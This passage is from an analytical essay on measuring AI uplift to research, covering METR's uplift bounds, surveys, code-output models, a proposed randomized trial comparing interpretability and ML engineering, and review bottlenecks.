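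In the second study, Chen and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten alignment failures. For seven of the failures, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for six researchers. The agents could try about 150 methods, and their figure is for the best one, whereas the researchers' figure is the average of one attempt each, with no chance to test or revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore decline to treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers could also use AI to search for papers and write up their ideas, so they were not working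 without AI.

Chen and colleagues tested one combination of people and AI by starting 30 agent runs from a researcher's idea and letting the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well, which suggests that an initial human idea adds little on problems with a clear score. The comparison doesn't show how much faster a researcher would work with an agent, because nobody stayed involved after handing over the idea.

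A modest change would turn this study into a trial of AI assistance. Researchers would get a GPU, eight hours and permission to revise their methods, and a random draw would determine which failures they could use AI on. Anthropic has released the software, so much of the preparation is already done.

### The protocol

The table assumes 90 researchers, a third of them from each field. They do 720 tasks in total, and paying them $150 an hour for four hours per task would cost about $430,000. If the spread in AI's effect is 0.3 both between people and between versions, and task times are as noisy as METR's, the trial could reliably detect a ratio of time ratios of about 1.6.

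| Part of the trial | Choice |
|---|---|
| Participants | 30 researchers who mainly work in each field. A short test measures their skill with AI beforehand. |
| AI-allowed condition | Participants may use any AI tools from a fixed list, with versions that stay the same throughout. |
| AI-disallowed condition | No AI assistance. Participants can query the model they are studying only through a program that logs every prompt. |
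| Tasks | Eight per person, all in the person's own field: four versions of each of its two tasks. Each task has eight versions in total. |
| Randomization | The experimenters pair versions by how long they took without AI in the pilot. Chance decides which of each pair allows AI, and in what order people do the tasks. Everyone starts each task with an empty workspace. |
| Timing | The clock includes waiting for agents and experiments. It stops for breaks and while reviewers decide. |
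| Endpoint | The finishing rule for each task, with at most five submissions. Unfinished and abandoned tasks count as eight hours. |
| Main analysis | Average time up to eight hours in each condition, by condition assigned. The main result is the time ratio for interpretability divided by the one for ML engineering, with an interval from resampling both people and versions. |
| Secondary analyses | The same comparison for evaluation work; a regression on log times; faults in the first list; reviewers' agreement; results adjusted for skill with AI. |
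| Reference runs | An agent attempts every version ten times alone, to show how much people add. These runs play no part in the main analysis. |
| Before the start | The team tests every version on people without AI, then publicly registers the rules and the analysis. |

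## Reading a task speedup as research progress

A twofold speedup on research tasks doesn't mean that a field advances twice as fast. People choose different tasks when they have AI, and the tasks in a trial are only part of their work. A field can also run short of computing power, reviewers or good questions. The earlier example in which safeguards arrived sixteen months late left out all of these effects, because it was based on progress speeding up in proportion to tasks.

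### Three measures of uplift

In May 2026, METR distinguished three ways to measure how much AI raises someone's productivity. "Old tasks" are the tasks a person would do on a typical day if AI didn't exist. "New tasks" are the tasks the same person chooses when AI is available, including any they do without it.

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
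- Uplift on new tasks is the same calculation for the new tasks.
- Uplift in value is the value of what the person produces with AI, divided by the value of what they would produce without it, when they can choose their tasks in both cases.

The first two are speedup factors for different sets of tasks. METR argues that, under some simplifying assumptions, value lies between them:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

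In METR's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests, with or without AI. Each document or pull request takes an hour without AI. AI halves the time for pull requests but doesn't change the time for documents.

| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 1.33 |
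| New tasks | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 1.50 |

With AI, she could finish her old tasks in six hours and use the other two to do a third more of each. If doing a third more of every task produces a third more value, her day would be worth 1.33 times as much. She would choose a different mix of tasks only if it was worth at least that, so 1.33 is the lower bound.

Her choice of tasks before she had AI sets the upper bound. She could have done two-thirds of the new tasks in eight hours without AI, but she did the old ones instead. The old tasks must therefore have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new ones, so the value of her day rose by a factor of at most 1.5. If the value of a day is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a factor of 1.41.

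The gap between the bounds grows when AI helps much more with some tasks than with others. If a pull request took five hours without AI and one hour with it, the three measures would be 1.67, 2.24 and 3.00. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical companion to METR's note, shows that the uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value without limit. Cunningham and Whitfill use the term "Cadillac tasks" for things people do only because AI has made them much faster. One of the two began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each would have taken him months by hand, and he had never thought any of them worth that much work.

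The inequality assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce the most value. The developers in METR's first trial give reason to doubt this, since they believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. METR acknowledges that such mistakes, and time spent learning new tools, can reverse the inequality. Suppose that pull requests take the engineer 75 minutes with AI, but she thinks AI speeds them up and switches to two documents and an average of 4.8 pull requests a day. The uplift is then 0.89 on her old tasks and 0.85 on her new ones.

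### Where a trial falls between the bounds

Participants who list their own tasks often leave out those that would take far too long by hand. METR thinks the tasks in its two developer trials were probably between old and new. If so, the measured speedup factor could be above or below the uplift in value. In the first trial, AI didn't seem to have changed which tasks developers did, so the three measures were probably close together. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, points out that trials become harder to compare over time as AI changes the mix of tasks.

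The measured speedup can be smaller than even the uplift on tasks developers did before AI if they also withhold the ones AI now shortens the most.

This could badly distort a comparison of fields. Suppose the five-hour example describes both ML engineering and interpretability, but the ML engineers have reorganised their work around agents and list new tasks, while the interpretability researchers still list old ones. The measured speedup factors would be 3.00 for ML engineering and 1.67 for interpretability, so AI would seem to help ML engineering 1.8 times as much, although it has the same effect on both.

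Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would choose with AI and which without it. In a trial, each participant could list the tasks they would do in a month with AI and in a month without it before assignment, and the experimenters could then randomize tasks from both lists. The list for a month without AI would give an estimate of the lower bound, and the list for a month with AI would give an estimate of the upper bound. The analyst should compare total hours rather than average log times, because the inequality is about totals. But the upper bound would be hard to estimate, since few people will agree to spend months building an app by hand. The experimenters would have to rely on forecasts for tasks like that.

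### Asking people about value

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. METR asked three questions about how AI changed the value of their work, including how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without it. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI. The median answer to a separate question about speed was 3 times.

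That order fits the inequality if people had their new tasks in mind when they answered the question about speed. METR had expected an even larger gap. In its example, someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The speedup for the whole week is then 3.9, even if AI doesn't speed up the other nine-tenths and the website is of little use.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively attributes this to its staff knowing about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains and lowering their answers accordingly. But they may have lowered their answers too far, do different work, or have fewer opportunities to switch to tasks where AI helps a lot. If METR's preferred explanation is right, people's answers depend partly on what they have read. Safety researchers have probably read more of METR's work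 than ML engineers have, so a survey could show AI helping safety researchers less than ML engineers even if it helped both equally.

The survey has other weaknesses as a substitute for a trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have unusual views about AI. Two of the questions about value should have produced nearly the same answer but didn't. Seven respondents gave answers of at least 10 to two or more of the value questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's developers misjudged time by a factor of 1.5. If survey respondents overestimated value by the same factor, a reported doubling would be an actual increase of about a third. Whether the same factor applies is unknown, because the people, the tools and the question were all different.

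A survey can cover what a trial of completion times leaves out, such as the value of the work and tasks that nobody would do without AI. METR recommends that AI companies run better surveys of this kind and ask managers or productivity researchers, not only workers. A survey run alongside a trial could show how much of their current work people in each field would drop if they lost access to AI.

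### From lines of code to research output

Records of output don't depend on people's memory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, it polled 130 people on its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

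Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, wrote a note in July 2026 on what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's whole output. He used a standard economic formula:

*Y* = *C*^*s* · *O*^(1−*s*)

*Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *O* is the amount of everything else a researcher does, and *s* is the share of time that went to coding before AI. If AI multiplies the code by *M* and leaves the rest unchanged, output rises by a factor of

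*U* = *M*^*s*

If researchers spend half of their time coding, *U* is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. AI would then help as much as making every researcher 2.8 times as fast at everything.

The share of one half is Kwa's rough median of what people he asked found reasonable. The result depends heavily on this share, since 30% would give a factor of 1.9 and 70% would give 4.3. If ML engineers and interpretability researchers both merged eight times as much code, their shares of 70% and 40% in the earlier coding example would imply factors of 4.3 and 2.3. Anthropic's figures cover the whole company, so they don't show whether the two groups' code grew equally.

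The result depends much less on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily extra code can make up for less of the other work. Kwa finds that *U* stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities from 0.5 to 2. If the elasticity is low, people soon have enough code and move to other work, so they would produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding more than 20 times as fast, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If the elasticity is high, they spend most of their time coding, and each hour of coding yields only about five times as much code. These differences nearly cancel out when code output rises about eightfold.

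They don't cancel out when all one has is a task speedup from a trial. Cunningham calculates how much total output rises if AI makes some of the work five times as fast and that work takes up 10% of a person's time:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if 10% is the share before AI | Gain if 10% is the share with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (people need both kinds of work in fixed proportions) | 8.7% | 40% |
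| 1 (the shares of time stay the same) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 (people readily switch to the faster work) | 40% | 8.7% |

The same fivefold speedup can therefore mean a gain of 9% or 40%. Recording how participants divide their time with and without AI would narrow this range. If they divide their time sensibly, the change in the shares shows the elasticity.

#### Doubts about the code

Kwa's estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, but AI may write more lines to do the same work. In METR's first trial, Kwa compared ten developers' completed issues and found that issues with AI allowed added roughly 1.8 times as many lines as issues without it (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves 4.4, which lowers *U* to 2.1. When Kwa also assumes that AI speeds up high-stakes code less than low-stakes code, *U* ranges from 1.84 to 2.08.

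Some of the code may also be barely useful. People at METR have had agents build a visualiser for all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Researchers may write more code than their research needs because coding with AI is fun. Kwa considers all these problems plausible but thinks they would have to be very large to bring *U* below 2, and he gives 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

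Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR and co-author of the report on its first trial, agrees that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula would then give about 1.6. Rush's objection seems right to the extent that the answer depends mostly on how useful the code is, which nobody outside Anthropic can check.

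Kwa notes that Anthropic stated in April 2026 that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. This can be true even if researchers' output more than doubled, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which multiplies the researchers' speedup to the power of 0.55 by the growth in computing power to the power of 0.45. With computing power unchanged, a researcher speedup of 2.83 times speeds up overall progress by 1.77 times, and doubling the overall pace would take a researcher speedup of about 3.5 times.

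A factor of 1.77 is not "well short of" 2, but it assumes that code output was eight times the baseline. In the first quarter, just before the statement, output was 5.8 times the baseline, which lowers the overall factor to about 1.6. Rush's assumptions about the later code would give 1.3. Anthropic has not published how it made its own estimate, so we can't tell from its statement which figure is closer.

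### More code than finished software

Software developers' output has grown much faster in the early stages of their work than in the late ones. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The table gives its estimates of the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI, relative to before |
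|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, while releases, the finished versions that developers publish, rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally went up, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

The study was not randomized. Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, but people may adopt a tool just as they get busier. To check for this bias, they applied the same method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub plan had no lasting effect on commits, but adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, was followed by a lasting rise of 23%. If that rise was bias, a similar bias would be small next to an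 increase of 180% but not next to one of 30%. The estimate for releases also covers only developers who had recently published one, which excludes most developers, including any who released their first product thanks to AI.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks, since people at each stage have to combine, check or approve what came from the stage before. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between that material and human effort. Their model holds human effort at the later stages fixed. If the two inputs initially matter equally at a stage, doubling the incoming code raises that stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by 26%. Kwa's model instead lets people move the time they save on coding to other work, which loosens the limit.

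Code review is one of these stages, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* examines it among 802 developers at the company that set out to double its output. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline. The paper's main estimate of the increase linked to each developer's own use of AI is smaller, at 1.46 times. Stricter methods gave even smaller estimates, one of which was not statistically significant.

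The total number of pull requests tripled because the company also had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But many defects don't lead to a reversal, and the study didn't measure what the added code accomplished.

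### Equal speedups and unequal progress

Even if a trial found the same time ratio in two fields, AI could speed up their progress by different amounts, because factors such as computing power limit them to different degrees. Suppose Greenblatt's kind of formula applies to both fields, but researchers' work has a weight of 0.4 in ML engineering, where large training runs matter most, and 0.7 in interpretability. If AI doubles researchers' speed in both, progress becomes 1.32 times as fast in ML engineering and 1.62 times as fast in interpretability.

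But computing power is also growing, by about threefold a year according to Kwa. If it triples in both fields, the totals become 2.55 for ML engineering and 2.26 for interpretability, so ML engineering overtakes interpretability. If the company gives all of the new chips to training runs, interpretability stays at 1.62. The weights are invented, but the example shows that the outcome can depend as much on how a company divides its chips as on how much AI helps each group.

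When review time is counted, AI may speed up ML engineering more than interpretability, because automatic tests can do much of the checking in ML engineering. Suppose a task takes 40 hours in either field, including two hours of checking in ML engineering and ten in interpretability. If AI halves the time for everything except checking, the task takes 21 hours in ML engineering and 25 in interpretability, which are speedup factors of 1.90 and 1.60. A trial that stops the clock while reviewers decide, as in the protocol above, would measure a factor of 2 in both fields and miss this difference unless it also recorded the reviewers' hours.

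A field can avoid this delay by checking less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) finds that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck in its work. If automatic tests can replace human checking in ML engineering but not in interpretability research, the gap between the fields will widen unless interpretability researchers accept more results that nobody has properly checked.

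The supply of good questions is harder to measure. Suppose each field finishes ten projects a year and AI doubles that to twenty. If the second ten are worth 90% as much as the first ten in ML engineering and half as much in interpretability, total value rises by a factor of 1.9 in ML engineering and 1.5 in interpretability. Interpretability could instead gain more, since it is a young field and may have more important questions that nobody has tried to answer. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue, so at least there the difficulty is choosing between them.

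AI may help with that choice, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and had its models propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which was given the session's outcome, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step was already good, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The test covered decisions within a project, not the choice of which project to start, and Anthropic did not report results separately for safety and capabilities research.
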